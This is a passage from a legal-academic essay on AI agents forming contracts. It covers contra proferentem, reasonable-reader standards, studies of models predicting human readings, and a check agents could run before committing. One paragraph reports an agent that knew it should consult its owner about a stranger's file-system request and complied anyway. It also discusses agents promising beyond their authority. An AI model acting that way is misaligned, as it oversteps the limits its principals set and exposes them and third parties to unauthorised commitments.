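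French law has a tie-breaker for negotiated contracts that doesn't depend on who drafted the term. Under Article 1190 of the Civil Code, a judge in doubt reads a negotiated contract in favour of whoever owes the duty in question, and a standard-form contract against the party that proposed it. The maker owed the delivery, so if the agents had negotiated the order, a French judge who could not settle the meaning from other evidence would give the maker until the 17th.

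### What *Lamps Plus* decided

The US Supreme Court divided in *Lamps Plus, Inc. v. Varela* (2019), which FindLaw reproduces, over whether contra proferentem helps to find out what the parties meant or only decides who loses. In 2016 a hacker tricked an employee of Lamps Plus, a company that sells light fixtures, into disclosing the tax information of about 1,300 colleagues. Someone then filed a fraudulent tax return in the name of one of them, Frank Varela, who sued on behalf of the group. Like most of the staff, he had signed an agreement to take disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court, but it did not mention group claims.

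The appeal court found the agreement ambiguous about whether employees could arbitrate as a class. Following California law, it applied contra proferentem, the rule that ambiguity is read against the drafter, here Lamps Plus, and let the class claim go ahead. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that arbitration under the Federal Arbitration Act, which governs such agreements, depends on consent, and that class arbitration is so different from the ordinary kind that courts may not infer consent to it from an ambiguous text. Contra proferentem could not supply that consent, because a court turns to it only after failing to discern what the parties intended. The rule "seeks ends other than the intent of the parties", and Roberts attributed it mainly to concerns about their relative bargaining strength.

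Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought the agreement was clearly broad enough to cover group claims, since it sent "any and all disputes, claims or controversies" to arbitration. But she argued that Varela should win even if it was ambiguous, because courts in every state read unclear terms against the drafter. Lamps Plus had drafted the agreement and could have excluded group claims in a sentence. The rule treats arbitration agreements like all other contracts, and in her view the federal act displaces only state rules that single arbitration out. She also rejected the idea that the rule is purely a matter of policy, unconcerned with what the parties agreed to, citing a leading treatise that does not base it on the public interest.

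Roberts better describes what the rule does in a case like the café's. If the court cannot tell whether "10 days" included weekends, learning that the maker's agent typed the phrase does not show what either firm meant. Kagan's argument makes more sense before the dispute begins, because a company that knows courts will resolve doubts against it, and leaves its form vague anyway, has in a way accepted the other side's reading. That reasoning suits Lamps Plus, which could revise its form whenever it liked, but it is hard to apply to a phrase that two agents produced at 2 a.m. and that nobody at either firm saw until the deal was done.

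On Roberts's account, the rule does not depend on human intention, so courts can apply it to agents unchanged. But it then only decides which firm loses when the phrase is ambiguous, without establishing the phrase's manifest meaning or the deployer's intent. His ruling rests on the arbitration act, so it does not stop a state court from applying the rule to an order for chairs.

### Whose words are they?

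The rule can only work against a party to the contract, and applying it requires a reason to pick one party over the other. The choice would be simple if the café had no agent and its manager had dealt with the maker's chatbot. No employee would have written "delivery within 10 days", but the message would have come from the maker, so the maker fits section 206's description of the party from whom a writing proceeds.

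The rule may apply even though the maker's chatbot composed this sentence for one customer. Under TransLex's *Interpretation against the party that supplied the term*, the rule can cover a contract that one party drafted for a single occasion, as well as standard terms. The Principles of European Contract Law, which a group of academics wrote, confine the rule to terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. Even under the Principles, the maker would have a weak case against applying it if the manager had only asked when the chairs would come. The reasons for the rule also apply here, because the maker, unlike a customer who sees one message, can instruct its chatbot to write "business days" and read through a few hundred conversations to see whether the instruction works.

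The rule is harder to apply if the customer's prompt produced the words. Suppose the manager typed "so that's delivery within 10 days, right?" and the chatbot answered "Yes, absolutely!" The phrase is the manager's, so a strict reading of section 206 would turn the rule against the café. But *Joyner*, relying on the treatise writer Corbin, requires that one party "actually" chose the form of expression, and a customer who restates what she has understood so far is hardly choosing contract language. A court might do better to set the rule aside and return to section 201. The maker should expect a café manager to count the weekend, while she has no particular reason to expect that the maker excludes it.

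A principal can also shape the text by prompting its own agent. If the café's owner had told the agent to "get delivery within 10 days" and the agent had copied the phrase into its first message, the café would clearly have chosen the words. The maker could not see that instruction, so it would normally be irrelevant to what the message meant. But there is less reason to exclude it when deciding who chose the words, because that question is about how the parties drafted the contract. The instruction would help the maker.

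When two agents have drafted the order together, there is usually no sole drafter to apply the rule against. The maker's agent may have written "two weeks", the café's agent countered with "10 days", and the maker's agent typed the final version. In *Joyner* the parties had discussed the disputed clause at length, both knew the property business, and both had the bargaining power to change the wording. The appeal court refused to apply the rule, and it thought that even proof that the developer had written the clause down would not show that he had chosen its language. The café's agent and the maker's agent could each easily have asked "calendar or business days?" If courts read the term against whichever agent typed it first, deployers would program their agents to let the other side go first.

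The case would be different if the maker's agent had presented a fixed order form and refused every change. The café's agent would then have had no say in the wording, however well it understood the form, and the café would be in much the same position as Varela.

The developer's influence is the hardest to account for. A model may write "10 days" without saying which kind of days because its training never rewarded the extra word. The developer is not a party to the sale, so a court cannot read the term against it. With a shop's chatbot, a court can treat the shop as the supplier of the term and leave it to complain to the developer. But if two agents run on the same model, they share the habit, and treating both sides as suppliers doesn't settle which one to read the term against. The developer could make millions of orders clearer with one change to its model, but contra proferentem gives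 it no direct incentive to do so.

### Should the reader be a person or an agent?

So far the reasonable counterparty has been human, although only a language model read the maker's message for the café that night. The reasonable person in the UN sales convention is "of the same kind as the other party", and UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model contract principles, uses the same words. Lawyers could plausibly argue that the standard should be a typical agent of the same type as the café's.

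Speakers are supposed to choose their words for their audience. The sales-law scholar John Honnold, whom Kryla-Cudna discusses, warned traders about "false friends", expressions that have one clear meaning to the writer and another to a foreign reader. Buying agents could be foreign readers of this kind. If nearly all of them take "10 days" in a supply order to exclude weekends, the maker's agent used the right words for its reader, and it seems unfair to judge the message by how a café owner would have understood it. Orders between agents may also contain data fields that a person never sees on screen, such as one marking weekends as excluded.

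Courts already apply what Cohen calls an average standard to trade usage, and a typical agent's reading would be another average of this kind. It might even be easier to establish than a custom of the poultry trade, since anyone can give the same message to a dozen models.

But the café manager reads the order on Tuesday morning and plans the opening around it. If its meaning depends on how models read it, she cannot notice that the chairs will come too late and fix the problem in time. Typical agents also change with every new release, so the meaning of the same phrase might change between March and June. And if most of them run on two or three companies' models, the quirks of those companies' training would in effect become contract terms.

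Sellers could also abuse a standard based on what a typical agent would understand. A maker might discover that popular buying agents misread a certain phrase about cancellation fees, and put the phrase in every order. The trick would work under this standard because typical agents misread the phrase. A reasonable person would not, so the maker could not rely on the misreading under the human standard.

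Much of the disagreement goes away if a court separates what the reader had in front of it from how the reader would understand it. On the first question, it makes sense to treat the agent as the reader. Moffatt did not have to click on Air Canada's link, because people who get a clear answer from a company don't usually look for a contradiction. But an agent can open every link in a message within seconds. If the café's agent opened the maker's shipping page at 1:40 a.m., the café has little reason to complain when a court assumes the agent had that page. The same applies to the hidden data field.

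On the second point, the person is the better choice. The court would ask what a sensible café manager would have understood if she had seen everything the agent received. That protects the café from tricks that work only on software. It also suggests that, for trade usage, the café still counts as a newcomer to the furniture trade. The maker could argue otherwise, because the model behind the café's agent has probably processed thousands of furniture quotes in training. But nobody sent those quotes to the café in this deal, and a company doesn't learn a trade's customs by owning an encyclopedia that describes them.

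Two firms can still choose to have machine conventions govern their deal. If both had signed up to a published ordering format that defines "days" as business days, they would have given the word the same meaning, and a court would enforce that meaning under section 201 even if no outsider could have guessed it. Solan's buyer and seller gave their private code for watermelons a shared meaning in the same way.

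The café and the maker had no such format. A sensible manager who saw only the order would have expected the chairs by Friday the 13th. If she had also seen the shipping page, she would have expected them on Tuesday the 17th and rented some chairs for the weekend.

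## Experiments on whether models can predict human readings

The café's claim for its chair rentals depended on what a sensible manager would have understood by "delivery within 10 days". Holding the furniture maker to that reading is easier to justify if its agent could have predicted the reading before sending the message. The law does not strictly require such foresight, and the boss in *Embry* would have been bound even if he had no idea how his employee would take his words. But if firms cannot predict how people will read their agents' messages, the rule gives them little help in writing clearer ones, and they will just pay for misunderstandings as they arise. Several researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 whether language models make such predictions well.

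### Hiding a clause from the reader

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, took signed contracts, hid one clause in each, and asked people and models to work out what it contained. They call this masking. Because the original clause is known, each guess is either right or wrong, however good the reasoning behind it.

The first three contracts came from American court files behind a paywall, which models were unlikely to have seen in training, and a dispute was invented for each. In the first, a rapper due to perform for $40,000 cancels after a fall. The hidden clause gives the agency that booked him its commission even if the show doesn't take place, unless the agency was grossly negligent. In the second, an injured worker promises his lawyers a third of whatever he recovers, or 40% once they file a complaint. The next day he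 accepts $60,000 from his employer without consulting them. The hidden clause entitles the lawyers to their full fee anyway. In the third, a drinks company tells its supplier that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles, then refuses to take them. The hidden clause lets the supplier charge for stock it is holding because of a purchase order "or forecast".

Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The readers included 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. Six models answered in 120 separate runs, each covering two of the disputes.

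The public chose the right answer 55% of the time, law students did slightly better, and lawyers reached 59%. The sample included so few lawyers that their small lead over the public could be due to chance. The models scored 88% overall, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Accuracy varied widely between the disputes. Members of the public were right 71% of the time about the lawyers' fee but only 32% of the time about the cancelled show, where the leading models scored above 90%. In the dispute over the bottles, the models did no better than the public, and the lawyers did worse than both. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought the buyer had to pay only for bottles covered by a signed purchase order, which is probably the usual arrangement.

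Arbel and Hoffman also asked a follow-up question about a detail of each hidden clause. People answered both questions correctly about 26% of the time, and models 54%. The clause about bottles let the supplier charge either its current price or the cost of materials and storage. In 84 runs, a model correctly answered that the buyer must pay for the bottles, but none of those runs got the price right. In 81 of them, the model chose the price listed at the start of the contract. The prominence of that price seems to have misled the models, much as BMW Toronto's chatbot mistook a loan balance for an offer.

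### How much the contract itself helped

Models have seen many contracts, so they might guess a hidden clause from what such contracts usually say. To test this, Arbel and Hoffman gave the models the questions and the contract's title but not its text. Accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. The change was not significant for the lawyers' fee and the bottles, but for the cancelled show accuracy dropped almost to chance. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the particular contract's language.

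Arbel and Hoffman also rewrote each contract to favour the other side and kept the questions the same. The models should then have changed their answers, and often did, but their accuracy fell to 60%. The researchers call the models "excessively obstinate".

A larger test used 119 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator, mostly in 2026. The six models recovered the hidden clause 87% of the time. For the two models with published training dates, 112 of the contracts were too recent to have been in the training data, and both did about as well on those as on the rest. The models were best at standardised documents such as promissory notes (98%) and worst at clauses that parties tend to negotiate, such as indemnities (61%).

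The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual commercial or legal default, and 59.8% of the time when it reversed the default. These figures are only suggestive, because a model sorted the clauses into the two groups. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, each of which reversed a convention. One was a licence that let the licensee sublicense to anyone without the owner's consent. On two of the five, every model chose the same wrong answer, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who have thought about a clause separately.

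Arbel and Hoffman say that the models' score of about 60% on unusual deals is still higher than that of every human group they tested. That comparison is shaky because only the models read the rewritten contracts and the 119 new ones. The lawyers scored 59% on the three original disputes, and nobody knows how they would have done on the strange licence.

Another test, with yes-or-no questions about 145 contracts, suggests that reading the contract helps models with hard disputes but isn't enough to resolve them. Models that saw only a description of the dispute were right on 26% of the hardest ones. Giving them the contract raised this to 49%, about the same as random guessing.

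### What drafters wrote and what recipients understand

Masking measures whether a reader can recover what the drafters wrote, while the objective theory is about what a reasonable person would understand from what they received. In the cancelled show example, only about a third of the public thought the agency would get its full commission, so a model that was right 90% of the time predicted the drafters well and ordinary readers badly. If an agency's AI agent sent a performer the same contract without the commission clause, the public's "wrong" answers would be the better guide to whether she would expect to owe the commission after an accident.

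In the bottles example, too, Arbel and Hoffman concede that the lawyers who insisted on a signed purchase order had made a sensible guess. Without the clause about forecasts, a reasonable buyer might well have read the contract as those lawyers did.

Even the public's answers are imperfect evidence of how recipients read messages. The participants knew that a clause was missing and tried to guess it, whereas a recipient reads what is there and decides whether to rely on it. The parties had also agreed on the missing clause, and Arbel and Hoffman accept that their test reveals little about points the parties disagreed on or did not want a court to fill in. They also warn that the method could go wrong when the parties don't share the usual language of a trade, as with the Swiss buyer and New York seller of chicken in *Frigaliment*. For example, a model might correctly guess that a furniture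 maker's form counts business days because such forms often do, but a café manager who has never seen one would count the weekend too.

### Simulating ordinary people

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, compared models' answers with people's actual judgments, which are closer to what an agent would need to predict. His starting example is *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, where Judge Wood had to decide how a reasonable person would take a commercial aimed at teenagers, with no practical way to find out what teenagers thought. Arbel reran three published studies with models as the participants, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. He used a new session for each decision so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. In one version of each experiment, the prompt told the model to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leans Democrat.

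Two of the studies changed one fact in a story and measured how the ratings changed. In Christopher Jaeger's study of negligence, someone causes an accident after skipping a precaution that is either common or rare, and either cheap or expensive. In Roseanna Sommers's study of consent, a shopper who mainly wants reward points buys something after a salesclerk lies to him, either about the product (calling a camera a bicycle) or about whether the purchase earns points. The table compares the human results with the average for models playing a person.

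| What changed in the story | What participants rated | Shift in people's ratings | Shift in models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, not 10% | Negligence (21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution is cheap, not expensive | Negligence (21-point scale) | +1.11 | +4.41 |
| The lie is about the points, not the product | How much the lie mattered (7-point scale) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
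| The lie is about the points, not the product | Consent (7-point scale) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

The average model rating moved in the same direction as the human one in every row, including the odd result that people see more consent when the lie is about what the shopper cares about most. But the sizes of the effects were often far off. The effect of common practice was nearly twice as large in the models' ratings as in people's, and the effect of cost, which was too small to be statistically significant in people, was four times as large. The models also rated the shopper's consent much lower, at 2.1 or 2.4 out of 7 depending on the lie, compared with 3.7 or 4.7 for people. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying "what tends to matter" than how much it matters.

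In the remaining study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, a company tells a consumer, orally and in a flyer, that there is no fee, but the contract's fine print allows it to charge $2.99 each time it processes his payment. Members of the public and legally trained people rated how far he had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Both groups gave enforcement the highest rating, consent a middling one and fairness the lowest. The public rated both consent and the likelihood of enforcement higher than the legally trained group did.

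All eight models put the three ratings in the same order. Arbel did not vary the story this time, so he could compare only average ratings, not the effect of changing a fact. Of the 24 averages (three for each model), 23 were within one standard deviation of the public's. This is a loose test, because people's ratings on a seven-point scale can vary widely, so a model's average could be far from the public's and still pass.

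The models closely matched the public on enforcement. On consent they fell about midway between the public and the legally trained group, and on fairness they were harsher than the public. Overall, five of the eight models were closer to the public and three to the legally trained group, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling the models to play a person brought their average ratings about 0.3 points closer to the public's.

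The fee dispute resembles *Moffatt*, since in both cases a company told a customer one thing and published another. But the study didn't ask people what they took the flyer to promise, which a court would ask first under the objective theory. Someone could read "no fee" as a firm promise and still expect a judge to side with the fine print.

### Asking for reasonable numbers

Contracts often leave quantities unspecified. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models 25 questions about such quantities, including how many days someone may take to accept a business contract with no deadline, how many weeks late a building project may be, and how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal amount. The models gave only the reasonable amount, 20 times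 per question. They dated from 2024 and 2025 and were prompted to answer with a number and no reasoning.

Patel and colleagues compared the spread and overall distribution of the models' and people's answers, and checked whether the models tended to give higher or lower numbers. They found statistically significant differences in spread on 20 questions, in overall distribution on 23, and in direction on 19. Many of these differences were modest, and they conclude that the models broadly track human judgment. Their results for contracts partly support this. The models did not differ significantly from people on any of the three measures for building delays, and their numbers for accepting a contract were neither higher nor lower overall.

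Other answers were much further apart. The median person would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median model answer was 90 days. People wanted a car manufacturer to spend 15% of its profits on additional safety features, while the models' answer was 5%. People would let an employer stop a former employee from working for competitors for six months, while the models' answer was twelve. Patel and colleagues write that no average or median from the models was "wildly divergent" from the human one, which seems too generous a description of the detention answers. They also noticed that the models' answers tended to favour governments and companies, although they had not designed the questions to test this. Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates.

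The narrow range of the models' answers may matter more than their averages for predicting how people will read a message. Nearly all the models gave the landlord 24 hours, while people's answers varied much more. On how much extra cost was reasonable in a $10,000 building contract, the typical person's answer was $500 from the human median, while the typical model answer equaled the models' median. If the models' readings of words vary as little, a model could read "10 days" the same way every time, even though a large minority of café managers would read it differently and the furniture maker needs to know about them.

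### Changing the prompt and the model

Most of the criticism of such methods concerns judges who use models to interpret legal texts. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that any such method must give consistent results when repeated with trivial changes, and must measure what its users say it measures. To illustrate the second requirement, they imagine estimating the sun's surface temperature by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal. Even a flawless survey would measure only what those people believe about the temperature.

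Grimmelmann and colleagues then retested published examples, including some from Arbel and Hoffman's earlier work. Small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt often changed the output enough to alter who would win. *Generative Gap Filling* quotes their statement that there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

Masking answers that objection well when the question is what the parties wrote. Contract law is a convenient place to try it, since lawyers generally agree that interpretation should give the parties what they intended. But no document contains a reasonable recipient's reading. Researchers can approximate that reading by asking many people like the recipient what they understood. Even with a perfect survey, a judge would still have something to decide because, as Arbel notes, contract interpretation is partly about what the parties should be held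 to.

Jonathan Choi, another law professor, tested how far models' legal judgments depend on wording. He rephrased each of five legal questions 2,000 times and concluded that the models were highly sensitive to phrasing. Arbel and Hoffman used his published figures to calculate how often GPT-4.1 would have changed its verdict. The verdict changed in at most 3% of the rephrasings for two questions and in 2% to 9% for a third. It changed in roughly 30% to 50% for the other two, depending on the measure. All five questions came from hard appeal cases, so the figures are more worrying for judges than for an agent that mostly sends routine messages, although the agent's rare ambiguous messages are also the most likely to end in a dispute.

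Choi also asked people and models about the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The models' answers differed from the average human answer by about 20 to 24 percentage points. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that the typical person's answer differed from it by 21 to 23 points. They use this to defend the models, but it also means that asking one of these models how people understand a word was about as informative as asking one stranger.

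Purushothama (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, reached a more negative conclusion. Changing the format of a question could produce "wildly different conclusions", and the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. In an example from Purushothama (2026), a contractor installs an in-ground trampoline and a child is later injured on it. The model has to say whether the contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covers the claim, considering only how ordinary English speakers would understand the word.

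By contrast, Arbel and Hoffman report that the researcher Johannes Kruse accurately simulated 2,835 people's answers to questions about ordinary meaning. Kruse gave his AI agents demographic profiles and simulated a whole survey, which may work better than asking a model for a single verdict.

Deliberate misuse is another concern. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues warn in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that the way companies design and develop chatbots may encourage legal interpreters to misuse them, by accident or on purpose. In a dispute over the chairs, each side's lawyers could try forty prompts and show the judge only the one that helped their client. Arbel and Hoffman would require them to disclose the model, version, prompt and settings, and would let the other side run its own query. Disclosure would not reveal the 39 discarded prompts, but the other side could soon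 find out whether a small change in wording reversed the answer.

Many of the experiments behind these criticisms used older models. Choi tested GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without letting them reason before they answered. Much of the work that Grimmelmann and colleagues discuss dates from 2024, including Arbel and Hoffman's earlier article and two opinions by the federal judge Kevin Newsom. For masking, Arbel and Hoffman used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that different models and prompts mostly led to the same answers. Outside law, Hua, Tang and colleagues found in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts came from how researchers scored the answers, and that modern models were steadier than people had believed.

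The instability that Choi found may therefore be smaller in current models. But the masking results don't establish this, because choosing among four fixed answers is an easier test of stability than 2,000 rephrasings. The age of the models also limits the more favourable studies, since Arbel's simulated people and the 26 chatbots in Patel and colleagues' study ran on models from 2025 or earlier. The objection about ground truth applies to any model.

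### The missing experiment

None of these studies showed people a chatbot's message and asked whether they took it as binding on the company. Such an experiment could use statements from real disputes, such as the Air Canada chatbot's answer about refunds within 90 days or Quinn's "Let's lock it in today at 3:30." One group would be told that software wrote the message, a second that an employee wrote it, and a third that software wrote it and can make mistakes. Participants would then say what they thought the company had promised and whether they would buy the ticket or bring in the car without checking further.

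These experiments would need to ask about the promise and reliance on it separately from what a court would do, because the study of the $2.99 fee shows that people may expect a court to enforce a term they consider unfair. The participants would also need to be the same kind of people as the recipient, since that is who the reasonable reader is. For the email that said "agreed, 1,000 units at $9", they would be people who sell metal parts to manufacturers.

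Models could then try to predict the results for each version of each message. To be useful to the manufacturer, a model would have to estimate how many suppliers would start cutting steel after reading the email, and how many fewer would do so if they knew an AI agent had written it.

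## An agent that checks how its words will be read

A model that can estimate how many suppliers would start cutting steel after reading an email could make that estimate before sending it. Computer scientists have given this step little thought. Agency law has always included the third party an agent deals with, but Riedl and Desai point out that computer science's standard picture of an agent has only two parties, the agent and whoever sets its goal. Researchers have therefore worked hard on making agents do what the user wants and much less on how agents should treat third parties.

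Because of this gap, the supplier loses a protection it would have with a human agent. A human buyer who exceeds her authority can be personally liable to a supplier who loses money as a result, and she may owe her employer too. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent who may spend up to $100 to send a document overnight spends $150 and has to pay the extra $50. An AI agent has no money to lose, so something other than the threat of a lawsuit has to stop it from promising more than it is authorized to.

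### The check, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer's agent checks every message to a supplier before sending it. It drafts a reply, then estimates how likely the supplier is to read it as a firm commitment and what the supplier would think the commitment was. It then checks whether the manager has authorised that commitment. If she has, or if the supplier is very unlikely to see a commitment at all, the agent sends the message. Otherwise, it rewords the draft, states the condition that has to be met, or asks the manager.

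The supplier would almost certainly read "agreed, 1,000 units at $9" as a commitment, and the manager has allowed only $8, so the agent must not send it. "Thanks, we are still comparing quotes" commits nobody but may lose the supplier's interest. "We can take 1,000 at $9 if our purchasing manager approves, and I'll confirm by noon" is more useful to the supplier, though it reveals that the firm might pay $9. Asking the manager first reveals nothing, but she may be in a meeting until three.

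The agent should make the estimate without seeing the manager's instruction, because anyone who knows about the $8 limit will tend to read an ambiguous message as tentative, and the supplier doesn't know about it. A better design would give a separate model the email thread without the instruction and ask what a metal supplier would do next. Using a model from a different developer would also help, since two copies of the same model may tend to interpret messages in the same way.

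The agent should be more cautious when a misreading would cost more. If the supplier takes a vague message about $9 as a yes, the manufacturer faces a bill $1,000 above its limit. If a question to the manager costs $20 of her time, it is worth asking whenever the chance of that misreading is above 2%. Rewording the message takes almost no effort, so the agent should try that first.

An agent may also recognise that it should ask but fail to do so. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, cite a case in which someone other than an agent's owner made a request involving its file system. The agent recognised that it should consult the owner first, but complied anyway. Ordinary software outside the model should therefore handle the last step. It could hold back any message that names a price above the limit until the manager releases it. This filter would catch "$9"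 but not "sounds reasonable", so it would still need the model's estimate for messages without a number.

### Working out what "sounds reasonable" conveys

Psychologists have a mathematical model of the kind of estimate the agent needs. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), explain it with three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses and one with neither. A speaker who can mention either a hat or glasses says "my friend has glasses". Two of the faces have glasses, but most people pick the one with only glasses, because a speaker who meant the friend in the hat would have mentioned the hat.

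The Rational Speech Acts model, which Frank and Goodman (2012) tested in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, expresses this reasoning as probabilities in three layers. In the formulas below, *m* is a meaning, *u* is what the speaker says or writes, and P(*m*) is the prior, or how likely the recipient thought *m* was before reading *u*. ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1.

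The first layer is an imaginary literal listener, who rules out meanings the words do not fit and then relies on the prior. T is 1 if the words are true of the meaning and 0 otherwise.

Literal(*m* | *u*) ∝ T(*u*, *m*) × P(*m*)

The next layer is a speaker who prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning. The number α measures how strongly she prefers them.

Speaker(*u* | *m*) ∝ exp(α × log Literal(*m* | *u*))

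The last layer is the pragmatic listener, which represents the real recipient. It infers from the words what such a speaker probably meant.

Listener(*m* | *u*) ∝ Speaker(*u* | *m*) × P(*m*)

Suppose a customer has named a price for his car and a dealer's agent can reply either "done" or "sounds reasonable". The reply can be firm or tentative. "Done" is true only of a firm reply, while "sounds reasonable" is true of both. If α is 1 and the two phrases take equal effort to write, the speaker chooses between them in direct proportion to the literal listener's probabilities.

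If firm and tentative replies are equally likely beforehand, a literal listener who reads "sounds reasonable" gives each a probability of 0.5, and one who reads "done" is certain that the reply is firm. A speaker with a firm reply therefore chooses between "done" and "sounds reasonable" in the ratio 1 to 0.5, and writes "sounds reasonable" a third of the time. A speaker with a tentative reply always writes "sounds reasonable". A customer who reads that phrase compares the two rates, one third and 1, and concludes that the reply is firm with probability 0.25.

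Suppose the two sides have already made an appointment to close the deal, which raises the prior for firm to 0.9. The same steps give 0.81. With these settings, the answer is always the square of the prior.

| Prior probability that the reply is firm | How often a firm speaker writes "sounds reasonable" | Probability that the customer reads it as firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
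| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

In every row, the phrase makes a commitment seem less likely, because a speaker who meant yes might well have written "done". The high figure in the last row comes entirely from the appointment. An agent that checks each sentence separately would miss the appointment's effect. BMW Toronto's chatbot wrote "sounds reasonable" and then proposed to "lock it in" that afternoon, so its check would have needed to cover both messages together.

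The numbers depend on the settings. In Frank and Goodman's original version, the literal listener ignores the prior, which lowers 0.81 to 0.75 and leaves 0.25 unchanged. As *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains, a larger α makes the speaker more likely to choose the most useful words. Raising α to 4 lowers the first result from 0.25 to about 0.06, but the result after the appointment falls only from 0.81 to 0.78.

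### From coloured shapes to bargaining

Frank and Goodman tested their model on sets of simple objects such as blue squares and circles. One group of participants bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and another bet on which object a speaker meant by a word. A third group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unknown word, which measured the prior. The model's predictions correlated with the listeners' bets at 0.99, and still at 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100.

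Those speakers had no reason to mislead anyone, but a buyer and a seller have partly opposed interests, and the seller may suspect that a vague answer is deliberate. Goodman and Frank note that the model can include aims other than informing, such as kindness. That would be useful here, because "sounds reasonable" may only be politeness.

The prior is also much harder to estimate in a negotiation than in an experiment with three shapes on a screen. A supplier's prior depends on earlier orders, trade customs and what the two sides wrote last week. The agent would need a language model to estimate it, and experiments so far suggest that models are better at recognising what matters to people than at judging how much it matters. The formulas are therefore more useful for showing what an agent should consider than for calculating a precise probability. A probability of 0.81 also wouldn't settle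 whether a court would find a contract.

Suppose the dealer's agent can also write "subject to approval", which is true only of a tentative reply. An agent that means its reply tentatively will then use "sounds reasonable" less often, because it has a clearer phrase. In the model, with even prior odds, this raises the chance that the customer reads "sounds reasonable" as firm from 0.25 to 0.5, and from 0.81 to 0.98 after the appointment. So if customers learn that an agent always states its conditions, they will take its unconditional messages more seriously, and the agent has to be careful not to leave a condition out.

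### Records that show what the agent may do

Riedl and Desai note that a human agent's job title, email signature or purchase order can justify a belief in apparent authority. Payment companies are building an electronic equivalent. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. The original version included a cart mandate, for the user's approval of a particular basket, and an intent mandate. According to AP2's earlier documentation, the intent mandate records the conditions under which an agent may buy something.

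Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the alliance's announcement to 28 April. With the donation, Google released version 0.2, which lets agents buy things such as limited-run tickets while the user is away. This version has a checkout mandate for what the user wants to buy and a payment mandate for how she wants to pay. Both start as open mandates, which contain her conditions, and become closed ones when the agent chooses a specific purchase.

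AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses an order for gold sneakers as its sample. The agent tells the user what it thinks she wants, and she approves the open mandates on a screen that runs without a language model. The mandates allow one pair in women's size 9, from one named shop, for up to $200. After she leaves, the agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the shop signs the details of the sale. The agent signs the closed mandates and sends them with the open ones, so that others can compare the purchase with her conditions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to make these comparisons, even if a language model handles the rest of the shop's messages.

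The shop and the payment companies see different conditions. The shop receives the checkout mandate, which lists the acceptable items and sellers, while the $200 limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that Verifiable Intent, a related framework from Mastercard, likewise gives merchants and card issuers different views to protect the customer's privacy. Hiding the limit also makes commercial sense, because a shop that knew the limit could raise its price to $200.

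The two mandates therefore have different effects on what the shop may reasonably believe. If the agent orders red sneakers, the shop can see that the user approved only gold ones, so it can't claim to have relied on the agent's authority. A secret price limit is more like the manager's $8. If the agent writes "agreed" to a price of $210, the payment companies should refuse the payment, but the shop's own records wouldn't show that the agent had exceeded its limit.

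The shop does know that the sale has to pass these checks. A shop that regularly sells through AP2 should probably treat "agreed" in a chat as a step towards a purchase and wait for the mandates before it counts on the money. Even when the protocol hides the limit, it is useful because it gives both sides a recognisable moment of commitment. It also lets the shop do the equivalent of asking the manager. If the shop is unsure whether it can meet the user's needs, it can insist that she return and confirm the purchase herself.

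But much ordinary business falls outside the protocol. Riedl and Desai warn that an agent can negotiate and make promises before it reaches the system that checks its identity and ability to pay. The bracket supplier starts cutting steel after an email and sends an invoice later, so it may never ask for a mandate. AP2's standard conditions cover items, merchants, amounts and payment dates but not delivery periods, so the café and the furniture maker would still have to argue about "10 days" unless someone added a condition that defined it.

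EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, is working on similar records and has asked for comments on a draft framework. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let companies in a card payment check before, during and after a purchase what the consumer had authorised. PYMNTS also found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. If checking the consumer's authorisation becomes routine, a seller that skips this step may find it harder to argue that it had no reason to know of the agent's limits.

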